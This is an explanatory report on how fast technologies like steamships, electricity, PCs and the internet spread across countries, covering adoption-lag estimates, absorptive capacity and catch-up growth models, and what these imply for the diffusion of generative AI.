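# How fast new technologies spread across countries, and what earlier ones imply for generative AI

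## What it means for a technology to spread, and what absorptive capacity is

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technique from its first users to the rest of an economy and to other countries. It can be slow and very uneven. Mills had used automatic looms since before the First World War, yet in 1946 only 6% of the looms in Britain were automatic, compared with 70% in the United States. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2003), in *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, give these figures in a study of 25 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001. They explain the difference by noting that American textile mills were shorter of workers than British ones, so labour-saving machines were worth more to them.

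Economists study such gaps because they may account for much of the difference between rich and poor countries. Comin and Hobijn cite an estimate by Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare that physical capital and workers' skills leave more than 60% of the 1985 differences in income per person unexplained. The rest reflects differences in total factor productivity, the output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Late or limited use of new technology is one of the likelier causes of low productivity.

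Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, has made this subject more urgent. The American company OpenAI released the best-known example, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022. People in virtually every country had tried it within days, according to *How do new technologies diffuse?* (2026), a chapter by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. The telegraph took decades to spread that widely.

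### General-purpose technologies

Economists most often compare AI with steam power, electricity and computing. They call each of these a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. This definition comes from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Electricity meets all three criteria. In the countries that Comin and Hobijn studied, electricity output per unit of GDP was on average a hundred times as high in 1990 as ninety years earlier, and electricity made the refrigerator and the radio possible.

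The need for further inventions helps explain why such technologies can spread slowly. Makers of electric motors improve them faster when many factories buy them, and factories have more reason to redesign their work around motors when the motors are good. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, point out that each side may also hold back because the other does. Users also have to make complementary investments, which are the training, reorganisation, equipment and data that a technology needs before it becomes profitable. In a 1998 model by Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg, the countries that have to spend least on these investments adopt first, but even they adopt with a delay. Comin and Hobijn thought this model fitted the historical pattern better than its rivals, but they doubted that the cost of these investments varies enough between countries to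 explain the gaps in adoption.

Generative AI has a good claim to be a general purpose technology. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), a paper for the OECD, concludes that it appears to show all three marks of one. Part of the paper's evidence for breadth is patent applications. The trade site PPC Land, in *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* (2025), reports 32,780 in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences, and 1,420 in banking and finance. Patents are weak evidence of breadth because they show what inventors hope to sell, not what people use. The evidence for the other two marks is firmer. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. It also lists products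 developers have built on the models, from assistants in office software to agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps.

Some researchers still dispute the label "general purpose technology" for AI. Vannuccini and Prytkova called it premature in 2021, partly because each neural network of the time was tied to one task, such as recognising images. That objection no longer holds, since a single chatbot now drafts letters, translates and writes code. Their other argument has held up better. They said that AI depends on chips, data and a few large producers, so it resembles an infrastructure like the internet more than a single technology. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, notes that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow, though extremely profitable, and argues that wide use across industries will require some new inventions. Whether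 AI fits the label also depends on how AI is defined. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, applied four definitions of AI to American patents. Between 3% and 17% of all patents counted as AI, depending on the definition, and the three marks of a general purpose technology were stronger under some definitions than others. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) treats the term as too modest for a technology that reaches customer service, programming, design and research all at once.

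There is little doubt by now that AI improves continually, but it is still unclear whether ordinary firms will reorganise around it. Baily and colleagues list this among their reservations, citing Bresnahan's observation that earlier AI spread mainly in firms that had been digital from the start and had little to reorganise.

### From invention to everyday use

"Spread" can mean several things, as the steamship shows. According to Comin and Hobijn, the steamship was invented in 1788, when John Fitch built the first one in Philadelphia. It arrives in a country when the first one joins that country's fleet, and the adoption lag is the number of years between invention and arrival. It then spreads among users as more shipowners buy one. Depth of use is how much of the country's shipping goes by steam. An owner with one steamer and thirty sailing ships counts as a user but adds little to depth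 of use.

For the steamship, the later steps took many decades after Fitch's boat. Early steamships had wooden hulls and were inefficient, and the first iron one appeared only in 1822, in Britain. In the United States, one of the leading adopters, steam did not overtake sail as the main source of growth in the merchant fleet until about 1875, more than 85 years after the invention. American yards still built over 200,000 tons of wooden ships in 1890, most of them sailing ships. Sailing ships did not disappear from the merchant fleets in the study until the 1960s.

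Sail was the predecessor technology here, meaning the earlier one that a new technology replaces or builds on. Generative AI builds on its predecessors, computers and the internet. A predecessor can hold a country back even when circumstances seem to favour a fresh start. Germany lost much of its modern shipping in the Second World War, then expanded its fleet almost sixteenfold between 1949 and 1960. Comin and Hobijn expected that if old technologies did not influence the choice, a country replacing nearly all its ships would buy the newest type, motor ships. But motor ships ended up making up no larger a share of Germany's fleet than of the fleets of Denmark, Finland and Norway, which had only doubled in size.

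Most of the historical data concern depth, or intensity of use. In comparisons between countries, this means how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to a leading country. Comin and Hobijn's proxies for it are the share of steel that each process produces, the share of shipping tonnage under sail or steam, trucks relative to GDP, and telephones per person. Data for the early years are mostly missing because governments start counting a technology only once it has proved important. Bell invented the telephone in 1876, but most countries published no figures on their networks until about 1900.

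### The S-shaped curve

If one plots the share of potential users who have taken up a technology against time, the line usually looks like a stretched S. It rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. Zvi Griliches documented the shape in 1957 in a study of hybrid corn in the United States, and researchers have since found it for many other products. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

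Here P(t) is the share that has adopted by year t, K is the ceiling at which adoption stops, b is the speed, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The yearly increase is bP(1 − P/K). It depends on both the share that has already adopted and how far that share is below the ceiling, so growth is fastest when adoption is half of K.

WIPO gives a plausible explanation for the pattern the formula describes. Potential adopters wait to see how the first users fare, either to learn from them or to be sure the technology is worth its price. With few users, there is little to observe. Once there are enough, adoption accelerates, often helped by falling prices or better infrastructure, until only those who are reluctant or can't be reached are left. The formula does not establish that this is what happened, because it is fitted to the data afterward and does not show why adoption began slowly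 or what set the ceiling. Some technologies also spread in waves, as each improved version replaces the last.

The vertical axis is a larger problem for comparing countries. The standard curve counts users, so a firm that tries a technology once a month counts as much as one that has rebuilt its work around it. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. The United States might be in the steep middle of the curve by the first figure but still near the bottom by the second. Estimates of the share of firms using AI differ even more. The US Census Bureau found about 17% of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months before. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, in which nearly all firms are small, whereas McKinsey's respondents come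 heavily from large corporations.

### Absorptive capacity

Some firms get more out of a technology than others that could have bought the same thing. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) offer an influential explanation in *Absorptive Capacity*, which they define as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, take it in, and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

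They start from the psychology of learning. People remember and use new facts by attaching them to old ones, so those who know more learn more easily. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP. The earlier knowledge has to come from sustained practice, not brief exposure. For firms, this means that doing their own research and development also makes them better at using other people's. It also means that early neglect can be hard to repair, because a firm that never invested in a field may later be unable to judge, or even notice, developments there.

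A firm's absorptive capacity is also more than the sum of what its employees know. Someone, whom Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, has to follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, who need enough background to understand. An engineer who keeps up with every advance in AI does little for an insurer if its claims managers can't understand her explanations. It also helps if employees know who has what expertise. But if everyone in a group shares the same specialised language, the group may stop taking in ideas from elsewhere.

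Criscuolo and Narula (2002), in *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity*, extended the idea from firms to countries. They stress that both countries at the technological frontier and those catching up have to absorb foreign knowledge. A country's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise, learn and apply outside knowledge, and it is built from skills, organisation and past experience. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen (2023), in *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D spillovers*, review the evidence and name education and a country's own research spending as the main ways to build it. Both are appealing partly because they are easy to measure. But average schooling is a rough measure of what Cohen and Levinthal meant, because it misses how knowledge moves inside firms.

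Shipbuilding shows how absorptive capacity can differ between countries. The United States switched from wooden to iron ships later than Britain, which had more people who could build them in iron. The historian C. Knick Harley, whom Comin and Hobijn cite, argued that American yards kept building in wood because their workers were skilled in it and iron shipbuilders were scarce.

A person has access to a technology if they have a connection, a device, an affordable price and perhaps a version in a language they read. Sometimes access is nearly all a user needs. In WIPO's example, a farmer can apply a new fertiliser without understanding its chemistry, whereas a company that buys advanced robots must also learn to program them, maintain them and fit them into production. Generative AI has uses of both kinds. Anyone who can type can ask a chatbot a question, but an insurer that wants AI to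 process its claims needs orderly data, new procedures and staff who can tell when the output is wrong.

Low use does not always mean a lack of capacity, either. The British weaving mills had less reason than the American ones to save labour. In cotton spinning, a shortage of skill even sped up adoption of the new machine. The older mule spindle needed operators with very particular skills. Such operators were plentiful in Britain but scarce in America, so American mills turned to the ring spindle, which did not need them.

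### Four views of generative AI

Rich and well-schooled countries usually adopted earlier technologies first and used them more. One view is that generative AI will follow the same pattern because absorptive capacity determines how fast a technology spreads, as skill-based models of catch-up imply. Others expect it to spread without the old lags, since it runs on phones, computers and networks that people already have. A more guarded position is that it will reach all countries almost at once, but that they will continue to use it very unequally. The most hopeful view is that AI can itself supply the missing skills by explaining, translating and advising where teachers and specialists are few, much as the ring spindle let American mills operate without mule spinners.

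## How adoption lags are measured, and how long they have been

Few countries have a record of the year in which the telephone or the tractor arrived, because official statistics start too late, so economists have to estimate it from later figures. Comin and Hobijn developed the best-known method for this in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They applied it to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. An earlier draft with the same title, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives an average of 47 years and breaks the estimates down by technology and region.

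The figures come from a historical data set called CHAT, which the two economists built with Emilie Rovito. It holds annual totals for each country, such as the tonnage of its steam and motor ships, the number of cars on its roads and the electricity it generates. These totals depend on how many people use a technology and how much each person uses it, so they do not follow the S-shaped curve that describes the share of users. On a logarithmic scale, they usually climb steeply and then flatten. The bend in the curve can help researchers estimate when the technology arrived.

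### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

In Comin and Hobijn's model, a technology such as the steamship is a series of ever better versions. A country where the technology arrived ten years ago has ten years' worth of versions in use. Each new version raises productivity, but the gain from added variety shrinks as versions accumulate, so use grows quickly after arrival and then more slowly. The model represents this slowdown with the term ln(t − T), the natural logarithm of the current year t minus the arrival year T.

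Suppose a technology arrived in one country in 1900 and in another in 1940. Between 1950 and 1960, the number of years since arrival, t − T, rises from 50 to 60 in the first country and from 10 to 20 in the second. Its logarithm rises by 0.18 in the first and by 0.69 in the second. Over the next decade the increases are 0.15 and 0.41. Growth is faster in the country that started later, and it slows more sharply. The increases of 0.69 and 0.41 are enough to work out that the technology arrived in the second country in 1940, without any data from that year.

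The amount of use does not affect the date. If the second country had used ten times as many machines throughout, every point on its curve would be ln 10, or about 2.3, higher, but the curve would have the same shape.

Real figures also rise for other reasons, such as economic growth and cheaper machines. The full equation allows for them:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)]

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, or of the output produced with it. The logarithm of GDP, y, is included because larger economies use more of everything. The difference y − l is the logarithm of GDP per person, and it has a minus sign because higher wages make the technology's output more expensive. β₂t is a steady trend, and β₁ sets each country's overall level. The 0.3 and 0.7 come from outside estimates of manufacturers' markups and of labour's share of income.

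Comin and Hobijn first fitted this equation to the United States alone. They then imposed the American values of β₂ and β₃ on every other country, so that only the level β₁ and the arrival date T could differ. They did this partly because estimating all the countries together was not feasible. They also considered the American data the most reliable, and in a joint estimate one country's bad data would have affected every country's results. Finally, the model assumes well-functioning markets, and they thought this assumption fit the United States better than it fit many other countries.

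The American values fit some technologies badly. Telegrams and passenger rail travel declined in the United States while they were still growing elsewhere, so the American trend is wrong for many countries. The fitted curve did worse than a flat line at the country's average in 20 of 60 cases for passenger railways and 12 of 44 for telegraphs, but in only 27 of 732 for the other 13 technologies combined.

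### Missing data and discarded estimates

There are 2,490 possible pairs of a country and a technology, but only 1,278 have more than ten annual figures. Comin and Hobijn kept the estimates for 836 of these. They dropped 397 because the estimated arrival came more than ten years before the invention, and 45 because the margin of error was too wide. They allowed the ten years for error, so a few of the estimates they kept are slightly negative.

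Estimated arrival dates can be impossible for several reasons. In some countries the data are too noisy to show the curve bending, so the equation fits the flat part and puts the arrival far in the past. In others the data begin so long after the arrival that the curve is already almost flat. In some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war, the use of a technology sped up over time, whereas the model assumes it slows down.

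The gaps could bias the results in either direction. Comin and Hobijn suspect that the missing estimates make poor countries look quicker to adopt than they were, because many are for older technologies, which poor countries were slow to adopt. But the filter can also raise the average lag, because an estimate that is 60 years too early will often be impossible and drop out, while one that is 60 years too late can stay in. The share of estimates lost also varies widely by technology. Comin and Hobijn kept 213 of 216 estimates for mobile phones, PCs and the internet, but only 67 of 142 for telephones and 29 of 94 for air freight. Comparisons of old and new technologies therefore partly reflect differences in which countries are included.

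They also tested the method on simulated data for computers, where it recovered the true lags to within about two weeks on average. This shows that the procedure works if the model is right, but it isn't evidence for the model itself.

### Lags by technology

The estimated lags average 47 years but vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years and a median of 35. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variance, compared with 18% for differences between countries. Another 11% reflects the overlap between the two, because the data cover different countries for different technologies. The remaining 17% is unexplained.

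WIPO repeated the exercise in 2026 for 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks and clean energy, and found an average lag of 41 years. The table lists the 15 technologies in Comin and Hobijn's draft and the six that WIPO added to the historical data. Its range covers the 10th to the 90th percentile of countries.

| Technology | Invention date | Mean lag, Comin and Hobijn (years) | Range (years) | Countries | Mean lag, WIPO (years) |
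|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 56–179 | 54 | 119 |
| Railways, passengers | 1825 | 101 | 65–126 | 60 | 78 |
| Railways, freight | 1825 | 83 | 32–124 | 41 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 17–103 | 44 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 8–100 | 67 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 25–74 | 93 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 19–67 | 76 | 39 |
| Trucks | 1885 | 40 | 16–65 | 58 | 38 |
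| Aviation, passengers | 1903 | 34 | 21–53 | 50 | 28 |
| Aviation, freight | 1903 | 44 | 24–62 | 29 | 41 |
| Oxygen-blown steel | 1950 | 16 | 9–28 | 39 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10–19 | 83 | 14 |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 | 10–17 | 70 | 14 |
| MRI scanners | 1977 | 5 | 3–7 | 12 | – |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5–11 | 60 | 6 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | – | – | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | – | – | 37 |
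| Wind power | 1978 | – | – | – | 23 |
| 2G networks | 1991 | – | – | – | 8 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | – | – | – | 7 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | – | – | – | 2 |

WIPO estimated common trends from all the countries together, rather than from the United States alone, used them to estimate the arrival dates, and repeated the two steps until the results stopped changing. The method comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies. These averages are close, which suggests that relying on American parameters did little harm overall, although the estimates for passenger railways changed a lot. The agreement is weaker support for the rest of the method, because all three studies share much of their historical data and use the same logarithmic term, and WIPO too had to discard many estimates,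 keeping 1,275 of 2,233.

### Are lags getting shorter?

Newer technologies seem to reach countries much sooner after they are invented. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the average lag is about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The decline is almost as steep for inventions from before 1950 as for later ones, so it began long before digital technology.

WIPO summarises its estimates by saying that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match its detailed results, in which the only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. It is closer to the average for all the technologies in the study invented since 1950, which is 16 or 17 years.

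Part of the apparent acceleration depends on what counts as the invention. WIPO dates mobile phones from the first call on a portable handset in 1973, but it dates 2G, 3G and 4G from their first commercial launch, which leaves out the years of development. Its figures for these networks also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Solar power, by contrast, has a lag of 56 years because WIPO counts from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954. WIPO dates the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although people were driving electric cars around 1900. Because an earlier date would add the same number of years to every country's lag, the choice of date can distort comparisons between technologies, but not between countries for the same technology.

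A bigger problem is that young technologies cannot have long lags yet. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they required more than ten annual figures for each country, so a country could enter the internet sample only if its figures began by about 1993, ten years after the invention date they use. The longest internet lags they report are about 11 years. Countries that came online later are missing, and the sample has only 60 of the 166 countries. The same limit seems to affect WIPO's result for 4G, where the data run from 2012 to 2023 and the longest lags are about four years.

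This does not explain the whole decline. By 2003 the aeroplane was a hundred years old, so a lag of 90 years could have shown up in the data, but the longest estimates are a little over 70. The fall from more than a century for ships to 34 years for passenger aviation is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. The very short lags for the internet and 4G come from the countries that got them early enough to be in the data.

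### How far apart countries have been

The merchant steamship is the most striking case of a long delay. Comin and Hobijn estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Japan's fleet was larger than Argentina's relative to the size the model would predict from each country's arrival date, but Japan's curve was steeper, so its estimated arrival is later.

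Each of these dates is an estimate of the arrival date that best fits the growth of the whole fleet, including the later and more efficient ships. None is the year of the first ship, and Fitch built his steamboat 25 years before 1813. WIPO describes adoption lags as the time until a country's first recorded use, which is not quite what the method measures. It also compares the telegraph's lag of almost 50 years, which comes from a fitted curve, with ChatGPT's lag of a few days, which comes from a count of first users. This exaggerates the difference, though it would be large anyway.

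The date for Japan is the least certain of the four. The equation explains 95% of the variation in the American figures but only 14% in the Japanese ones, because Japan lost almost its entire merchant fleet in the Second World War. Rebuilding the fleet made the curve steeper, and in this method a steeper curve implies a later arrival, so 1901 may be too late. Japan was also not a rich country when it adopted the steamship. Its income per person in 1870 was 42% of the average for the countries that now make up the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

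The average for the other OECD members is a better test of whether rich countries differed by decades. The table below, calculated from the regional estimates in Comin and Hobijn's draft, shows how many years after the United States each technology reached them on average. A minus sign means it arrived earlier.

| Technology | Britain | Japan | Other OECD | Four East Asian economies | Latin America | Sub-Saharan Africa |
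|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 17 | 88 | 43 | 124 | 89 | 117 |
| Telephone | 18 | 16 | 24 | 77 | 37 | 66 |
| Electricity | −6 | 5 | 12 | 47 | 33 | 49 |
| Cars | 0 | 15 | 18 | 49 | 24 | 33 |
| Aviation, passengers | −5 | 0 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 29 |
| PCs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Internet | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The other OECD countries were decades behind the United States in adopting ships and telephones, one to two decades behind for electricity and cars, and only three years behind for passenger aviation. So the claim that rich countries differ by decades holds for some nineteenth-century inventions, but not for twentieth-century ones.

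Japan caught up earlier than most. It adopted electricity sooner than the other OECD members on average, and PCs only three years after the United States. By 1980 its income per person was 26% above the OECD average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan shortened their lags later and faster. They got telephones and cars even later than the African countries in the sample, but the internet only two years after the United States. Their incomes grew by about 6% a year between 1960 and 1995. Comin and Hobijn point out that growth and shorter lags came together in both cases, though this does not show which caused the other.

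The differences in adoption lags are much smaller for PCs and the internet than for earlier technologies. The gap between the United States and Sub-Saharan Africa was 66 years for the telephone and four years for the internet. But the internet figure is based on only three African countries, because only countries that adopted it early enough to have ten years of data by 2003 could be included.

WIPO's larger sample also shows poor countries catching up in the timing of adoption. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* states that advanced economies used to adopt technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average, and that this lead has since shrunk. The trend lines in WIPO's working paper imply that a technology from 1820 typically took about 39 years to reach an advanced economy and 94 to reach a developing one. For a technology from 1973, both lags are about 14 years. For inventions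 after 1990, the lag again falls faster in advanced economies, but that result depends on only 12 estimates for them.

### Usage lags

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) compares countries by their usage lags, without fitting curves. A country's usage lag is the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as that country does now. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had as many PCs per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

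This measure needs only one figure for each country and a long series for the United States, so it avoids most of the problems with missing data. But it doesn't distinguish late arrival from limited use. A country could have had electricity as early as the United States and still have a usage lag of 50 years because few households could afford much of it. The measure also makes little sense for a technology that people have begun to abandon, so Comin and colleagues measured each technology while it was still the most advanced of its kind, such as telephones in 1970 and cars in 1990.

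The lags were long even where incomes were fairly high. Among countries whose income per person in 1970 was less than 50 years behind the American level, usage lags for electricity, tractors and telephones were generally at least as long as the income lag. In poorer countries they were much longer. In 1990, 70 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Ford Model T. Countries that were more than 50 years behind the United States in electricity in 1970 did not produce enough to keep one 60-watt bulb per person lit.

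The spread of PCs looks less hopeful when measured by usage lags than by adoption lags. The average country was 66 years behind the United States in cars in 1990 and 18 years behind in PCs in 2002. As a share of the technology's age, these lags were almost the same, at 63% for cars (66 of 105 years) and 62% for PCs (18 of 29 years). For the internet, the average lag was 9 years out of a possible 19, or 47%. A third of countries still had fewer PCs per person in 2002 than the United States had in 1981, when IBM introduced its first PC.

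Mobile phones, by contrast, had an average usage lag of 8 years in 2002, out of a possible 29, and 32 of 145 countries had more mobile phones per person than the United States. This is the clearest case of a real narrowing in these data, and it shows that how recent a technology is does not by itself determine the size of the relative gap.

Countries that were slow to take up one technology also tended to be slow with later ones. The correlation between a country's usage lag for electricity in 1950 and its lag for PCs in 2002 was 0.82. The usual explanations are lasting differences in income, skills and institutions. The main exceptions were Ireland and three of the fast-growing East Asian economies. In the first version of the paper, Comin and colleagues report that South Korea went from 48 years behind in electricity to 2 years behind in PCs, Singapore from 42 to 0, Hong Kong from 44 to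 5, and Ireland from 36 to 5.

### What a delay costs

Comin and Hobijn also use their model to calculate how much poorer a country is if it always adopts technologies late. They start from American private-sector productivity growth since the Second World War, about 1.4% a year. A country that is always one year behind therefore has productivity 1.4% lower. Lower productivity also reduces the return on investment, so the country has less capital per worker. With a capital share of 0.3, this raises the loss to about 2% of income for each year of delay (0.014 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.02).

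A country that adopts every technology ten years late has e^(−0.02 × 10) = 0.82 of the income it would otherwise have, a loss of 18%. If it is 30 years late, it has e^(−0.6) = 0.55 of that income, a loss of 45%. Being 30 years late with the steamship alone would reduce its income far less.

Comin and Hobijn compared the model's predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries and concluded that adoption lags explain about a quarter of the differences in income per person, and perhaps more. For a country with a twentieth of American income per person, the estimate implies that income would be a little under half the American level if adoption lags were the only difference. Lags account for a much larger share of the income gaps among rich countries.

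The calculation assumes that each country's average lag on the sampled technologies is typical of all the technologies it uses. That is a strong assumption when many of the estimates for poor countries are missing. The calculation also leaves out how much countries use a technology after it arrives, which Comin and Mestieri consider the main reason incomes diverged in the twentieth century.

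## The case that absorptive capacity sets the pace

Countries that were slow to take up electricity were usually slow to take up computers as well. Economists who think absorptive capacity sets the pace argue that using a new technology takes people who can judge whether it is worth having, install it, repair it and change their work to suit it. Training these people takes decades, but their skills are useful for one technology after another, so the same countries come first each time. If these economists are right, generative AI will spread in the same order, even though almost anyone can open a chatbot. People will use it most, and get the most from it, in countries where people spend many years in school and offices already run on computers.

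### A model of catching up

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) gave this idea its standard mathematical form. Nelson and Phelps argued that education matters most in work that keeps changing, because educated people are better at telling promising new methods from bad ones. Other growth theorists of the time treated education as making workers more productive at fixed tasks. Their evidence came from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted profitable innovations earlier. Those farmers could follow the technical journals and the Department of Agriculture's advice. A farmer who got little out of the journals was prudent to wait until his more educated friends had succeeded with a method.

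In the model, T is the best technology known anywhere, called the frontier, and A is the level that a country actually uses. Each year the country closes a share φ of the gap:

change in A = φ × (T − A)

The share φ rises with schooling, and the frontier grows at a steady rate g. A country far behind has a large gap to close, so it grows quickly at first. Its growth slows as it gets nearer, until it is growing at the same rate as the frontier. From then on its level is a constant fraction of the frontier:

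A / T = φ / (φ + g)

Suppose the frontier grows by 2% a year. A country with little schooling and a φ of 2% settles at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.02), or half the frontier level. The frontier was at that level ln(2) / 0.02 = 35 years ago, which is the country's lag. A well-schooled country with a φ of 8% settles at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02), or 80% of the frontier level, which puts it 11 years behind. These values of φ are only illustrations, but they produce lags about as long as the historical ones.

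Both countries end up growing at 2% a year. In this model, better schooling moves a country permanently closer to the frontier but does not permanently raise its growth rate. If the first country improved its schools enough to raise φ from 2% to 8%, it would get halfway to its new position relative to the frontier in about seven years.

Schooling matters more when the frontier moves faster. If g doubled to 4%, the two countries would settle at a third and two thirds of the frontier, so the well-schooled one would have twice the other's level instead of 1.6 times. Their lags would shrink to 27 and 10 years, because the frontier advances further each year. Lags can therefore shorten while gaps in technology widen. If the frontier stood still, both countries would eventually reach it, and schooling would make no difference in the end. Developers are improving generative AI very quickly, so on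 this model skilled countries should have a larger advantage with it than with a slower-moving technology.

### A threshold for catching up

Nelson and Phelps's model is optimistic in one respect: any country with some schooling eventually grows as fast as the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, changed the assumption behind this. In the original equation a country gains most from the frontier when it is furthest away. They supposed that a country very far behind also finds it hard to catch up, perhaps because the newest technology does not suit its workers and equipment. They therefore multiplied the catch-up term by A/T. Leaving aside a country's own inventions, its technology then grows each year by

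φ × (1 − A/T)

This growth rate can never be more than φ. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, the country with a φ of 8% settles at 75% of the frontier level. The country with a φ of 2% always grows by less than 2% a year, so it keeps falling further behind. If it began at half the frontier level, it would be at a quarter after a hundred years.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using a general equation that allowed for either, and the version with a threshold fitted the data better. They estimated that a country needed its adults to average 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind in total factor productivity over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had more schooling by then, but only Mali,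 Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

The figure of 22 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same growth records that they then compared it with. They say that this is not a formal test. The threshold also depends on the form of the equation, and when they include a constant term, the estimates imply no threshold. When they add controls such as climate, life expectancy and trade policy, the direct effect of schooling is no longer statistically significant, but the catch-up term still is.

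Even if the threshold is real, few countries today would fall below it. But the figure of under two years of schooling applies to the whole economy in the late twentieth century, and in the model the threshold rises when the technological frontier advances faster. It could be much higher for AI.

### Twenty-five technologies in rich countries

Total factor productivity measures technology only indirectly, but Comin and Hobijn looked at the technologies themselves. Their 2004 study of 23 industrial economies is the main historical evidence that a country's skills and earlier technologies affect how fast it adopts new ones.

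Comin and Hobijn describe the general pattern as "trickle-down" diffusion. Most of the technologies they studied came from the leading economies of the day, and rich countries used them most. For telephones, televisions and cars, the correlation between use and income per person was around 0.8. Other countries then caught up, and Comin and Hobijn estimate that they did so more than a third faster after 1945 than before.

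To find out what distinguished the heavy users, they ran this regression:

Y = d + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + e

Y is the logarithm of how intensively a country used a technology, averaged over five years. It does not measure when the technology arrived. The term d is specific to each technology and period, so the regression compares Italian telephones in the 1920s with French telephones in the same decade, not with Italian trucks. The Xs are the country's income, schooling, trade, politics and use of other technologies. Each β measures how much Y rises with one X when the others are equal, and e is what remains unexplained.

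Income matters most. A country with 1% higher income per person used technologies slightly more than 1% more intensively. Before 1970, at a given income, a secondary school enrolment rate three percentage points higher went with about 1% more use. This effect is modest, since a 30-point difference in enrolment would matter no more than an income difference of about 8%. For recent decades, Comin and Hobijn got better results by measuring the education of adults. One percentage point more adults with higher education went with about 1.6% more use.

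Schooling mattered most for the spread of electricity, mass communication and personal computers, and little or not at all for textiles, steel and ships. For PCs, the share of adults with higher education was the best predictor among the schooling measures, though this result rests on only 28 observations. The pattern is consistent with the view that generative AI will spread faster in more educated countries, provided that AI resembles PCs more than textile machinery.

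Openness to trade had a small positive effect. Countries whose exports and imports were 12 to 15 percentage points higher relative to GDP used technologies about 1% more. Trade with technologically advanced partners did not have the particular benefit that Comin and Hobijn expected.

Politics made a larger difference. Military regimes used technologies about a third less than other governments at the same income, and countries where nobody with a formal government post held executive power used them over a quarter less. More surprisingly, countries with effective legislatures also used them less. Comin and Hobijn suspect that people with a stake in the old technology lobby legislatures to block the new one. In support of this explanation, politics and trade clearly mattered only for technologies that had a predecessor in the data, where there were established producers to protect. Opposition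 to new technology has sometimes been violent, as in 1753, when weavers wrecked the house of John Kay, the inventor of the flying shuttle.

Using earlier technologies helped countries adopt later ones. Comin and Hobijn found that a country that produced 10% more electricity relative to GDP used other technologies about 1% more. A country that had used a technology's direct predecessor 10% more used the technology itself 1.6% to 3.6% more, depending on which other variables they included. They treated the telegraph as the predecessor of the telephone, for example, and railways as the predecessor of trucks and cars. The predecessor result is the most suggestive one for generative AI, which depends on computers and the internet, but it held only for transport and mass communication. They found no significant effect in telecommunications, the group closest to AI, and a negative effect in steel.

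The table shows how the coefficients differ before and after 1945. An asterisk marks those at least twice as large as their standard error.

| Variable | Whole period | Before 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (log) | 1.04* | 1.11* | 0.91* |
| Primary enrolment, to 1970 | 0.40* | 0.20 | 1.17* |
| Secondary enrolment, to 1970 | 0.19* | −0.13 | 0.33* |
| Openness to trade | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
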